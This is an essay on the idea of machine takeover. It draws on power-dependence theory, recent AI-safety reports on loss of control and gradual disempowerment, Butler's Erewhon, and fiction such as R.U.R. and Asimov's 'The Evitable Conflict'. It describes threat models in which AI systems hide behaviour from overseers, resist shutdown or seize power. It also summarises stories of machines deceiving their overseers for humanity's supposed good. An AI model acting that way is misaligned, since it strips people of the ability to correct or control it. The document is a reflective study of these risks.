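# Would a growing robot workforce come to rule the people who built it? Machine takeover from Butler's Erewhon to 2026

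## What would it mean for machines to grow into power?

Machine takeover is the idea that machines built to serve people could end up governing them. The English writer Samuel Butler raised it in 1863, and novelists, engineers, economists and philosophers have argued about it since. The basic question is who would make decisions if machines came to outnumber people and do nearly all the work.

Whether machines have grown into power depends on how many there are, how badly people need them, and who prevails when there is a conflict. Everyday talk about robots taking over tends to treat these as the same thing. Machines can do most of the work without being in charge, as dishwashers do in many homes. People who can switch the machines off have less control if doing so would leave a city without food.

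### Numbers, need and power

*Robot population* means all the machines that do work a person would otherwise do. It includes welding arms in car factories and each running copy of a software agent, a program that carries out long tasks without a person directing every step. Software agents are hard to count, unlike welding arms. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a householder who lets an AI assistant fix a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of small, cheap agents, some of which no longer exist a few months later. The assistant and its copies could be considered one agent or eighteen. Counting running copies gives eighteen while the job lasts and perhaps none afterwards. Because the number of copies can rise and fall so much within a day, a headcount is much less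 informative for this population than for people, and the amount of work done is probably a steadier measure.

One party's *dependence* on another is how much it would lose if the other stopped supplying it, given the alternatives. A family in a village with one shop depends on the shopkeeper. If a second shop opens, the family depends on the shopkeeper less, even though it eats as much as before.

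*Leverage* is the ability to get one's way by threatening to withhold something the other side needs. A babysitter who asks for double pay at seven o'clock on New Year's Eve has it, but not on a Tuesday when three others are free.

*Power* is the ability to decide what happens, or to block it, against the wishes of others. This is close to the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power*, that one person has power over another to the extent that the first can get the second to do something the second would not otherwise do. Power can differ from formal authority. The chair of a residents' association signs the budget, but if only the treasurer understands the accounts, the treasurer may decide what goes into it.

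Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power *over* others from power *to* do things, which is a looser sense of the word. Much confusion comes from switching between the two. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and new abilities, but the patients gain too, and nobody has to lose. Power over others, however, requires someone who is subject to it. Machines could therefore become enormously capable without anyone taking orders from them, so showing that they will become capable is not enough to show that they will rule.

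### When neither side is in charge

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, tied power to dependence in one equation:

$$P_{AB} = D_{BA}$$

A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. It equals B's dependence on A, which rises with how much B cares about the things A can grant or deny, and falls as B finds other ways of getting them. B's power over A likewise equals A's dependence on B, and A's advantage is A's power over B minus B's power over A.

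Emerson's example is two children, A and B, who have nobody else to play with. To use invented numbers, if each child's dependence on the other is 5, each has a power of 5 over the other, neither has an advantage, and they take turns. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A but not with B. A now needs B less, so A's dependence falls to, say, 2, while B's stays at 5. A's power over B is still 5, but B's power over A is only 2. Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate, possibly without any of the children understanding what has happened.

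Before the newcomer arrives, neither child is in charge, but each can make the other give way on a great deal by threatening to go home. Emerson suggests that the relation may then control them both. If both numbers rise from 5 to 50, neither child gains an advantage, but each has ten times as much power over the other. People and machines could end up like this, with people needing machines for food and medicine, machines needing people for electricity and repairs, and neither able to dictate to the other.

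That balance could tip if machines came to depend less on people, even if people became no more dependent on machines. This would happen if robots mined the ore, ran the power stations and repaired other robots.

The playground example also gives a less expected result. Suppose A is an employer, B is a worker, and the newcomer is a robot that can do B's job. The robot makes the employer less dependent on the worker, so the employer gains power, but the robot gains none.

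It is hard to get from dependence to machine rule by Emerson's equation alone, because Emerson wrote about persons and groups, which make demands. Power in his sense appears only when one side demands something that the other resists. A city depends heavily on its water pumps, but pumps do not bargain. Dependence on a machine gives that machine power only if it can in some sense hold out for something; otherwise the power belongs to whoever can shut the machine off.

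Most adults' leverage comes from being able to withhold their work, which is why so much of the debate is about the *labour share*, the part of national income paid for human work. The International Labour Organization's measure covers wages, benefits in kind, employers' social contributions and the part of self-employed people's income that pays for their labour (Our World in Data, *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)*, 2026). A machine's effect on the labour share depends partly on whether it is a *substitute*, which replaces workers, or a *complement*, which makes them more valuable. A bulldozer is both, because it makes its driver's hour worth far more than an hour with a shovel and replaces other workers who would have used shovels. Brynjolfsson (2022) argues in *The Turing Trap* that workers whom machines complement remain indispensable and so keep their bargaining power, in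 politics as well as in the labour market, while workers whom machines replace lose it. Workers' living standards can still rise while the labour share falls. If output doubles from 100 to 200 and total pay rises from 60 to 90, workers earn 50 percent more, but their share falls from 60 to 45 percent.

### Four ways it could turn out

In a *takeover by revolt*, machines seize control openly and by force. This would be easy to recognise, because systems would keep running after their operators ordered a shutdown, copies would turn up on computers without the owners' consent, and power stations or weapons would stop responding to the people responsible for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions for severe cases of this general kind: the systems must have the capabilities to undermine human control, be inclined to use them that way, and be deployed where they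 have the opportunity. The lead-up might be much harder to notice than the takeover itself, since the relevant capabilities include hiding behaviour from overseers.

In a *takeover by drift*, control would pass to machines through many small and mostly voluntary steps, without a fight and on no particular date. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave this process the name now in common use. On any given day an observer might see nothing wrong, because elections would still take place, ministers would still sign papers, and the economy may well be booming. The less visible signs would be that officials overrule the machines a little less often each year and eventually not at all, and that nobody in the ministry can explain its decisions. Proposals to go back to the old way would fail because competitors who kept the machines would win.

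Writers on AI safety often use "loss of control" for two different things. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes passive loss, where people hand over decisions out of trust or competitive pressure until oversight stops being practical, from active loss, where systems work against oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts both under one heading. Readers have to check which is meant, because evidence for one may not be evidence for the other.

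Another possibility is *rule by the owners*, in which the machines do exactly what a very small group of people tell them to do. Because people remain in charge, this is not a machine takeover. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the economic route to it. If labour's share of income shrinks a great deal and governments do not redistribute, most income goes to the owners of capital and land, and nobody else can easily win back influence through hard work. The off switches would work, but only a few people could reach them. Everyone else might live comfortably on dividends or state payments, but as Brynjolfsson points out, they would have little power to stop those in control of the technology from cutting the payments off.

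Under *continued human control*, machines do nearly all the work and people at large still decide. This allows a great deal of *delegation*, which means handing a decision to an agent while keeping, at least formally, the right to overrule it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the systems, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. An observer would see arguments lead to changes. For example, a town council votes to remove an agent from its planning office, the agent is gone the next month, and the town still issues building permits.

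Early on, that town would look a lot like a drifting one. The only reliable way to tell them apart is to try to reverse a change and see whether it stays reversed.

The outcomes can also combine. Owners who leave every decision to their machines can gradually lose control, just as a public can. "People" is also an imprecise word for whoever is supposed to be in control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They stress that one group can have control while another has lost it, and that a group can lose control at one level and keep it at another. For example, a family might choose its own doctor and dinner in a world where no human has any influence over energy policy.

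### The chain from work to rule

To get from a growing robot workforce to machines that rule, five things have to happen:

1. Machines multiply.
2. People come to depend on them.
3. People lose leverage.
4. Machines gain the ability to decide.
5. The change cannot be undone.

Sienicki and Sienicki set out a shorter sequence, in which AI systems take over consequential authority, human agency erodes, and realistic ways of restoring it disappear. They insist that each step from one stage to the next needs its own argument. Each of these five links also needs its own argument, because it can fail even if all the earlier ones hold.

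Machines may not multiply very far if they stay expensive or run short of energy. Or they may multiply without people depending on them much. If every robot vacuum cleaner stopped working tonight, for example, people would clean their floors by hand.

People can depend on machines and still keep their leverage, so long as the machines or their owners depend on people about as heavily. Emerson thought a lopsided relation would be unstable, and listed four ways to restore the balance. The weaker party can want less of what the stronger supplies, find another supplier, give the stronger party a new reason to value the relation, or join with others so that the stronger party has nowhere else to turn. Trade unions rely on the last of these. It is also the one that robots threaten most directly, because an employer that can use machines instead of workers still has an alternative when the workers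 unite.

The leverage that people lose may go to the machines' owners, or to nobody, rather than to the machines. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control through disruption by AI without any AI gaining it. If a town's automated payments, deliveries and water supply all fail on the same morning, its residents lose control of their day without anyone or anything else gaining it.

Finally, even if machines make many of the decisions, people may still be able to take those decisions back. An airline pilot can take over from the autopilot only because the pilot still knows how to fly. Taking back an economy would require skills, spare equipment and an institution with the authority to order it, all of which decay with disuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts control as lost when regaining it would be impossible or extremely costly, so "cannot be undone" should not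 be read too literally.

A chain this long is less likely to hold than it sounds. If each link had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier links held, the whole chain would have about a one in three chance. But a revolt might take a shorter route. Capability, propensity and opportunity do not require a large robot population or a fall in the value of human work, so a few very capable systems in the wrong place might be enough, even while people were still in full employment. A large robot population would still help a revolt. In Bales's account of the case for taking takeover seriously, machines that outnumbered people and already ran much of the economy and the military might be able to seize further power, provided they could coordinate.

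## What did Samuel Butler argue?

In Samuel Butler's account, machines take over without a revolt. People feed, repair and improve them a little more each year until the machines are in charge.

Butler, a clergyman's son, refused to enter the church and left England in 1859 to farm sheep in New Zealand (Allen, 2023, *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy*). There he read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published that same year. On 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, printed his letter "Darwin among the Machines", signed "Cellarius". In 1865 the same paper ran his "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night thoughts"), in which he argued nearly the opposite of the first piece. Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), a posthumous collection, reprints both. The fullest version of his argument about machines is in *Erewhon*, his satirical novel of 1872.

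*Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the idea of self-reproducing machines, traces some of the ideas in Butler's argument to Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* (1844), whose narrator marvels at machines making machines, and to the American botanist Asa Gray, who in 1860 compared natural selection to the way people improve their boats. Butler combined the two ideas and asked whether people or machines would end up in control.

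Butler's letter compares the lever with the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, and argues that machines advanced from one to the other in far less time than plants or animals take to change much. Usefulness to people plays the role of natural selection, since people copy the designs that serve them and drop the rest. Butler thinks watches may one day make clocks extinct this way. Engineers also keep giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he expects to do for them what intellect has done for people. He concludes that we are building our own successors and will one day be to them what the horse and the dog are to us.

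Butler thinks machines would still need people while they were gaining power. If every animal in Great Britain died and foreign trade stopped, he says, a great many people would die too, and machines would be at least as badly off without people. He still expects machines to hold "the real supremacy", just as people rule the animals they depend on. But this comparison also undercuts his conclusion, because if people can depend on cattle without being governed by them, they could depend on machines in the same way.

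The letter ends with a call for war to the death against every machine. Butler says that anyone who objects that this is impossible has admitted that the servitude has begun. But he is treating dependence as servitude, and people depend on water without being its servants.

### The Book of the Machines

The narrator of *Erewhon* crosses a mountain range into an unknown country whose people destroyed most of their machinery some five hundred years earlier. A scholar there gives him the treatise that started it all, and he translates it, skipping the parts he finds too obscure. Chapters 23 to 25 of the novel consist mostly of this translation. The argument therefore belongs to an invented author in a country that Butler is making fun of. It runs roughly like this:

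1. Machines' lack of consciousness today proves nothing about later. Someone looking at the young earth, a hot ball with a cooling crust, would have sworn that nothing conscious could ever come of it. The treatise's author adds a dilemma. Perhaps a potato that sends its shoots towards a cellar window is already a little conscious, in which case a steam engine may be too. Or perhaps it isn't, in which case conscious people descend from unconscious things, and conscious machines could do the same.

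2. Machines improve much faster than bodies. The author supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, and sets against this what machines have done in the last thousand, which is one twenty-thousandth of the time. He is not afraid of any existing machine, only of how fast they are changing, and he sees no comparable improvement coming in people.

3. Machines already breed machines. People have to help, but red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. Nor does a machine have to make copies of itself. No thimble ever made a thimble. Each part of a steam engine comes from special machinery that makes only that part, and putting the parts together is another department of the same system, so an engine is more like a city than like a single animal.

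4. Competition makes people do the machines' struggling for them. Animals improve because the weak die and the strong breed. Machines can't fight one another, but their users compete, and anyone who fails to promote the good machines and scrap the bad ones falls behind, becomes poorer and may even die.

5. The servant becomes the master by steps too small to notice. An engine works only if people feed it and look after it. The author lists the stokers, miners, coal merchants and crews of coal ships who spend their lives doing so, and wonders whether more people already tend machines than tend other people.

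6. Stopping has become ruinous. Suppose people lost every machine, down to their knives and clothes, together with all machine-made food and all knowledge of mechanics. The human race would die out in six weeks, apart from a few stragglers. Giving up steam alone would be terrible enough. The population has grown on the strength of it, so the effect would be like doubling the number of people overnight without any more food.

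The author therefore concludes that people should quickly destroy every machine they can do without, because delay will only increase the suffering.

Butler expects most people to object that machines can only become what people want them to be, because a machine that stops being useful is scrapped. His best answer is that the users of machines compete with each other. If a mill owner scraps his steam engines on principle, rival mills keep theirs and take his customers, and soon there are about as many engines as before. Competition favours whatever gives one user an advantage over another, which may be quite different from what is good for people as a whole.

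Some of the author's friends object that an engine has no will of its own and that its driver can stop it whenever he pleases. In several pages on free will, Butler has the author reply that a man's actions follow from his constitution and circumstances as regularly as a machine's do. The driver can stop the train, but he "can only please to do so" at points that others have fixed, or when something unexpected blocks the line. He obeys his employers because they give him food and warmth, much as the engine runs because he gives it coal and water.

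The example is instructive even if one rejects the determinism. The driver controls the brake, but the timetable and his need for a wage determine when he uses it. A right to overrule a machine is of little use to someone who would lose his job for exercising it, though in 1872 people still wrote the timetable that constrained the driver.

### People as domestic animals

According to the treatise, many Erewhonians have heard the warning and don't mind. They expect people to be happier as the machines' domestic animals than in their present wild condition. We are kind to our horses and dogs, and the machines would have even more reason to be kind to us, since they would need people to help them reproduce, feed them, nurse them when they were sick, and bury their dead or turn the remains into new machines. They would rule "with a rod of iron", but they would not eat us. The change would also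 be too gradual to hurt anyone's pride suddenly. On this view, most people will put up with any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing at a lower price. Butler had made much of this argument in the voice of Cellarius himself in the 1863 letter, but by 1872 he had given it to the other side of the debate.

This reply is stronger than it looks, because it starts from the premise that machines will rule and challenges only the assumption that this would be bad. The treatise's writer has no real answer except disgust. He cannot bear the thought of anything ever surpassing his race, just as he could not bear to think that his remotest ancestors were anything but human. Butler is mocking him here, because Darwin had asked *Erewhon*'s readers to believe something very like that about their own ancestors thirteen years earlier.

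But Butler openly makes this reply conditional, saying there is no need to worry about man's happiness "so long as he continues to be in any way profitable to the machines". The machines would be kind to people for their usefulness, as a farmer is to a working horse.

Butler also gives reasons to expect the condition to fail. In the letter, he argues that machines will need people to reproduce only until they develop reproductive organs of their own, which people have every interest in bringing about. In the treatise, machines have begun to feed themselves. A spade or a plough is powered by the bread, oats or hay that a person or animal eats, whereas a steam engine burns its own fuel. People make such improvements to save themselves trouble, but each one also removes a chore for which the machines were supposed to keep them. In Emerson's terms, people lose power over the machines as the machines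 come to depend on them less.

The machines would not necessarily kill everyone. A dog that does no work can have an excellent life with a family that is fond of it. But its welfare then depends on the family's fondness rather than its own usefulness, so the complacent Erewhonians would need some reason to think that machines would be fond of people, and they don't offer one. Even a very well-kept dog has no say in whether the arrangement continues. These Erewhonians discuss how comfortable people would be, but hardly mention what people could do if the comfort stopped.

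Machines may have no interests of their own, in which case nothing can be profitable to *them*. The condition would then be that people stay profitable to whoever owns the machines. This is a more ordinary worry with the same structure, and the difference may not reassure a worker whom nobody needs to employ.

### Machines as detachable limbs

In "Lucubratio Ebria", Butler corrects "a previous correspondent of this paper", meaning himself, for treating machines as creatures and expecting them to triumph over mankind. He now thinks of them as extra limbs. He argues that an ape lengthened its arm when it first learned to carry a stick, and that its descendants have been adding to their bodies ever since. He describes an umbrella as an organ and says a man keeps his memory in his pocket-book.

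The same theory appears in *Erewhon*, in the only serious attempt to answer the treatise. Its author calls man a "machinate mammal", an animal equipped with machines. Other animals' limbs are all part of their bodies, but people also have machines for limbs, some of them hundreds of miles away. When a man digs, the spade's handle lengthens his forearm and its blade serves as a new kind of hand. If this is right, people have no more reason to fear their machines than their own legs.

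The limb theorist's one fear is that machines will make life so easy that weak people survive and have weak children, until the human body withers into a useless remnant. Victorian readers would have recognised this worry about degeneration. The limb theorist also proposes to classify people by horsepower, because a man who can afford a steamship ticket commands limbs that a poor man lacks. He finds that only millionaires have the full set of limbs. In the 1865 article, Butler calls the Rothschilds, the banking family, the most astonishing organisms the world has yet seen.

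Butler is mostly laughing at snobbery here, but the joke raises a serious possibility. If machines are only limbs, the people who own the most of them could end up ruling everyone else. The limb theory is a reply to the fear of rule by machines, and it doesn't address rule by their owners.

The theory that machines are extra limbs also doesn't fit some of its own examples. Both works describe a train as a giant foot that five hundred passengers "may own at once", but the passengers have only bought a ride. The railway company decides where the train goes, even if all five hundred would rather go somewhere else. The train therefore behaves like a limb of the company, whereas a spade behaves like a limb of the person holding it. A machine that acted against the wishes of everybody involved wouldn't be anyone's limb. So the theory is true of a machine only while somebody controls it, and the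 two Erewhonian authors disagree about whether people do control machines.

### The destruction of the machines

Cellarius wanted to destroy every machine. The treatise argues that this would kill nearly everyone in six weeks, so it proposes destroying all the improvements of the last three hundred years instead. Its author would have preferred five hundred but accepts three hundred as a compromise.

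The Erewhonians destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years. They agreed on that limit after several years of arguing over whether to spare a kind of mangle, a laundry press that washerwomen used a great deal. They finally ruled it dangerous and set the limit just far enough back to include it.

A civil war between the "machinists" and the "anti-machinists" is said to have killed or driven off half the population. The anti-machinists won, then wrecked the more complicated machines and burned the engineers' workshops and every treatise on mechanics. But during the fighting they had used every known improvement in the art of war, and the war produced several new weapons. Butler writes that the Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion insisted on this. If the anti-machinists had refused to use modern weapons on principle, they would probably have lost to an enemy that used them,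 so they had to compete in machinery before they could end that competition.

The treatise's author admits that the machines he wants to destroy are harmless, but he fears what they will become and wants to act while people still can. This reasoning gives no natural place to stop. If a machine is dangerous because of its possible descendants, the argument applies to a mangle or a lever about as much as to a steam engine. The Erewhonians arrived at their 271-year cutoff only by haggling.

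In the story, the remedy lasts. By about two hundred years before the narrator's visit, passions had cooled, and scholars were digging up fragments of old machines and writing studies of what they had been for. They had largely recovered the knowledge of how the machines worked, but nobody wanted to use them, any more than an English antiquarian wants to use flint arrowheads. However, Erewhon sits behind a mountain range that hardly anyone crosses. A country that gave up steam while its neighbour kept it would be in the same position as the mill owner who scrapped his engines, and would also face a rival with an army.

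### How seriously did he mean it?

Some reviewers took the machine chapters as an attempt to make Darwin's theory look ridiculous, and Butler was mortified. In a letter to Darwin (*From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872* in the Darwin archive), he called the idea that machines would supplant people "obviously absurd" and said he had developed it for fun and meant nothing serious by it. He had included it in the novel to show how easily a clever person can make an absurd proposition plausible. His real target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which the theologian Joseph Butler argued from likenesses between nature and the Bible's account of divine government that both came from God.

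In *From Samuel Butler 30 May 1872*, Butler assured Darwin that a new preface would show that he had not intended any "villainy by the machines". In that preface, dated 9 June, he denied any wish to laugh at Darwin and hinted that his target was a "specious misuse of analogy" in a book he did not name.

There are reasons to doubt some of this. Darwin was an old friend of Butler's father, and Butler admired Darwin enormously and had been his guest that same month. Butler had also written the argument out three times in nine years, counting a version for a London paper in 1865, which suggests it was more than a joke. Even the drunkenness of "Lucubratio Ebria" was a pose. The article opens with a glass of hot whisky, but in a private letter, printed in his published notebooks just before *Darwin among the Machines*, Butler says that he weighed nearly every sentence and wrote it "upon tea, not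 upon whiskey".

Allen thinks the disclaimer is misleading, and writes that a satirist who expects readers to miss his intention "is writing in the wrong genre". Allen's best evidence is that in 1887 Butler described all his other writing on biology as a development of the machine chapters. By then Butler had written several earnest books about evolution, in which he denied any sharp distinction between living things and machines.

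That shows that Butler took the premise seriously, but not that he expected machines to conquer anyone. *Babbage Meets Darwin* treats the speeches in *Erewhon* as representative of his own thinking, but they contradict one another, and Butler later recalled believing more in the limb theory than in its rival. He gave the limb theory only a couple of pages in the novel, partly because the rival theory was more amusing. He was probably puzzled by where to draw the line between life and machinery, but thought the idea that steam engines would come to rule was a good joke.

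We can't judge whether Butler was right by whether he was sincere. His confession to Darwin is useful mainly as a warning that he deliberately made parts of his argument look better than they were.

### Which steps are arguments and which are analogies?

*Notes on the Argument-Structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the Machines'* warns that analogy is seductive and can draw attention away from what matters. Butler's comparison of machines to clover, which needs bees to reproduce, does this. It answers a quibble about the word "reproduction" by showing that a thing can reproduce even if it needs help. But a bee doesn't know what sort of clover it is helping to make, whereas engineers choose which engines to build and can build different ones next year. To show that people have lost control of how machines multiply, Butler would have to show that engineers don't really have this choice, and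 the comparison doesn't show that.

Butler's argument that machines will go from servants to masters is weaker still, because it depends on the idea that whoever tends a thing serves it. Gardeners spend their lives tending roses and take no orders from them. A stoker takes orders from his employer, not from the engine. Butler's remark that machines serve only on condition of being served is true of engines only in the sense that they stop without coal.

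Butler's claim about consciousness rests on a good argument, but it shows only that conscious machines are possible. He may not need it, since competition would push mill owners towards steam just as hard if no engine ever felt anything. His claim about speed is an extrapolation. Steam engines improved quickly because many people were working on them, and how long that could continue depended on those people and on whether machines could one day take over the work of invention.

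Butler argues that humans depend on machines so completely that they would die out within six weeks without them. But his example also takes away clothes and knives, and people have always depended on tools like these without being ruled by them. His point about steam is much stronger because it concerns one recent invention and explains how a society can come to depend on something it didn't need a century earlier and can't easily give up.

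Butler's best argument in the book is about competition. It assumes only that people who hold back from using machines lose out, and doesn't depend on biology or on machines having minds. It explains how people who each act sensibly can end up in a situation none of them would have chosen. Together with the point about steam, it gives him a real case that machines will multiply, that people will come to need them and that going back will be very hard. He has no comparable argument that the machines themselves will ever decide anything, and relies instead on comparisons with the horse, the dog and the servant.

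## How did later fiction explain the loss of human power?

Butler left a gap in his account of how humans would lose power, and later novelists and playwrights had to fill it because a plot has to show how one situation leads to the next. Their explanations are hard to reconcile. In some stories the machines want power and seize it, in others they want nothing, and in two they take over out of kindness.

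These stories are not evidence about real machines, since an author can make anything happen. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) argues more modestly that such stories help people reason publicly about a scenario, dismiss unfounded fears, and consider fears that at first sounded far-fetched. The important questions here are therefore what causes each author proposes and whether those causes could operate outside the book.

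### Power that nobody takes

In "Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter of George Eliot's last book (1879), the narrator admires a machine that weighs gold coins and rejects the light ones. His friend Trost expects such machines to free people for better things, but the narrator has doubts. He argues that if machines come to repair and reproduce themselves, natural selection will favour them over people because they aren't conscious, and so don't get bored or anxious as they work. People would lose their work, then their strength and wits, and finally die out, and the machines would never have been aware of them.

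Butler's treatise argued at length that machines might become conscious, but Eliot's argument works better if they don't. Butler thought she had "cribbed" *Erewhon*. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), a survey of early writing about machines that reproduce and evolve, calls the reality more complicated. The weak point in Eliot's version is the idea that machines compete with people. Natural selection would set them against each other only if both needed the same things. A coin-weighing machine needs nothing that the clerk has, and he is displaced because the bank no longer wants to pay him.

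In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people lose power without competing with machines. They live underground, each alone in a room, and a worldwide Machine with no desires of its own supplies their food, air, medicine, music and conversation. A human committee governs in name, but its members only announce changes whose origin nobody can trace. Technicians each understand only one part of the Machine, so nobody understands the whole. When the "mending apparatus", which repairs everything else, falls into disrepair, people complain about the faults and then get used to them. Eventually the Machine stops and they die.

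People in Forster's story lose power through lost knowledge, without anyone or anything gaining it. Each step of the loss is easy to believe, because real specialists do learn more and more about narrower subjects. It is harder to believe that almost nobody would keep the old skills alive out of fear or curiosity, or for profit. Forster has to make nearly everyone incurious, and he lets a few outcasts survive on the surface.

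The American writer and magazine editor John W. Campbell imagined a thinking machine in "The Machine" (1935). As Taylor and Dorin summarise the story, a human-like race builds the machine and sets it to make better versions of itself. The result looks after everyone so well that they lose their intelligence, manners and ability to fend for themselves, and begin to worship it. The machine concludes that it is bad for them and leaves the planet.

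This ending is meant to be hopeful, but the machine decides to leave without giving its worshippers a say, and they would have had none if it had decided to stay.

### Rossum's robots

The Czech writer Karel Čapek published his play *R.U.R.* in 1920, and its first performances in 1921 made the word "robot" famous. The initials stand for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that makes artificial workers on a remote island. The robots are made of flesh rather than metal, mixed in vats and assembled like cars. They also do the factory work, and only the managers are human.

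Čapek works out the economics in detail. One robot replaces two and a half workers. The price of a robot has fallen from $10,000 to $120 in fifteen years, and running one costs less than a cent an hour. Čapek updates Butler's argument about the mill owner by having Busman, the commercial director, cheerfully explain that factories that don't buy robots are going bankrupt. Domin, the head of the company, admits that every worker will lose his job, but promises that within ten years everything will be free and nobody will need a job.

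The next act takes place ten years later. Workers have risen up and smashed robots, someone has armed the robots so they can defend themselves, and the robots have killed a great many people. Governments have since bought robots as soldiers. A newspaper reports that robot troops have massacred more than seven hundred thousand people on a commander's orders. The robots are by now numerous, armed and doing people's jobs, but they still follow orders. Then robots in Le Havre form a union and call on all robots to exterminate mankind, keep the factories, railways and mines, and return to work immediately.

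As robots surround the house, the managers argue about whose fault it is. Dr Gall, the head of research, confesses that he secretly altered the temperament of some robots because Helena, Domin's wife, begged him to. She thought that robots who were more like people would hate people less. Busman dismisses this explanation because Gall changed a few hundred robots at most, about one in a million. He blames the company for making too many robots, and says an uprising was bound to follow once they were stronger than people. He adds that Domin could not have prevented it, because the factory's output depended on supply and demand, and each new order "added its own pebble to the avalanche".

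Busman's figure of one altered robot per million doesn't settle the matter, because that one could lead the others. Radius, who commands the attack on the house, is one of the robots Gall altered. So is Damon, who later heads the robots' government. Gall sold him to a firm in Le Havre, where the first robot union appears. The plot therefore supports both men's explanations. Mass production and the arms trade made the robots able to win, and Gall's experiment made some of them want to.

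### The formula

The robots need people only to make more robots. Their designer left out the ability to reproduce because a worker doesn't need it, and even the best robots wear out after twenty years. Making new ones requires two substances that Gall can prepare only by following old Rossum's manuscript, which Domin keeps in his safe. The managers call the manuscript their trump card. Domin plans to sail away with it on a gunboat and wait. He thinks the robots will give in after a month without production.

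This is pure leverage in the sense used earlier, and Čapek shows several ways it can fail. The robots seize the gunboat first. The threat is too slow, because the robots would not die out for two decades and the people in the house have perhaps an hour. Nobody has yet told the robots what they stand to lose. That same morning, Helena burned both copies of the manuscript, hoping that women would have children again if robot-making ended. The robots still depend on what the manuscript contained, but people can no longer offer it to them, so a threat to withhold it cannot work.

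Before the managers discover this, they vote on whether to trade the manuscript for their lives. Domin reminds them that whoever holds the secret will be master of the world, and that mankind would never again be free of the robots. They choose to sell anyway. There are some thirty people on the island, and it is hard to blame them, but the vote exposes a weakness in any control that depends on a few people guarding a secret. (When Busman suggests cheating the robots by keeping part of the manuscript back, Domin refuses, because it would be dishonest.)

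The robots win and then find that they cannot make more robots. Their factories turn out more goods than they can store, all meant for the next generation, but the robot-making machines produce only lumps of bloody meat. The robots have spared one man, the builder Alquist, because he works with his hands, and now they beg him to rediscover the formula and threaten him if he doesn't. He would have enormous leverage over them if he knew the formula.

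The play is more about who can produce a next generation than about the revolt. People become infertile when their lives are most comfortable, and the robots can no longer make more of themselves once they have won. At the first signs of revolt, Domin proposes changing how robots are made. He wants a factory in every country making "national robots" of different colours and languages, trained to hate one another so that they can never unite. The play ends when two of Gall's robots fall in love and Alquist sends them off as a new Adam and Eve.

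Čapek never properly explains why human births stop. Gall blames a surplus of labour, Alquist blames idleness, and Helena's old nurse calls it a punishment from God. The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* treats it as part of a critique of mechanisation, in which people lose basic human traits and are doomed before the revolt begins. The end of births makes sense as satire, but it is the weakest causal step in the play. Gall's explanation of why nobody tries to halt production is much stronger. He says the public would lynch anyone who proposed it, because the robots make life so much easier, and that it may already be too late to go back.

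Čapek complained that critics paid too much attention to the robots, replying that he "was much more interested in men" (quoted in Jerz, *RUR*, 1999). These critics had debated the play's meaning at a London theatre in June 1923, where G. K. Chesterton took for granted that it was about industry and capitalism (The Spectator, 1923).

### Newts, who can breed

Čapek returned to the same problem in his novel *War with the Newts* (1936), but the newts, which are intelligent sea creatures, need no formula to reproduce. A ship's captain gives them knives to fight off sharks and gets pearls in return. A business syndicate then sells them around the world as underwater labourers, and governments arm them for coastal defence. As the newts multiply, they run short of the shallow water they live in, so they begin to blow up the continents to make more coastline.

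The newts still depend heavily on people, who sell them their explosives, their tools and much of their food. Countries could stop the destruction if they all refused to trade, but each keeps trading because another would take the business if it stopped. This explains the loss of power more convincingly than the burning of a manuscript, because it requires no accident. In the last chapter, Čapek reveals that the newts' commander, the Chief Salamander, is really a man who had been a sergeant-major in the World War.

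### Guardians

In two mid-century American stories, machines take power because people ordered them to prevent harm. Neither story relies on the earlier explanations, revolt and neglect.

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots called humanoids arrive in a small town and offer free service. Their one directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". People sign over their property in exchange, and learn only afterwards that the humanoids will take over the cooking and driving, because knives and cars are dangerous. The humanoids also count unhappiness as harm, so they give drugs or brain surgery to anyone who stays unhappy. By the end the hero has nothing to do but sit with his hands in his lap and insist that he is happy.

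Williamson's townspeople lose power before they become dependent, the reverse of the order in most of the other stories. They could manage well enough without humanoids when the humanoids came, and they become helpless because they are no longer allowed to do anything. The loss traces back to the humanoids' inventor, Sledge. He stopped trusting people after a war fought with weapons based on his own discoveries, so he made sure that no one could ever change the humanoids' directive. He meant the directive kindly, but when he sees the result and tries to destroy the system, he cannot get past the safeguards he built.

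Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is far gentler. Four Machines plan the world's economy, and their first law forbids them to harm people. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, has noticed small errors, such as a late canal and a steel surplus, and suspects that members of an anti-Machine society are disobeying instructions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that the Machines allow for disobedience in their calculations and that the errors are deliberate. According to Calvin, the Machines have concluded that humanity would suffer without them, so they are easing their opponents out of influential jobs with as little harm as possible. They won't explain themselves because the explanation would hurt people's pride.

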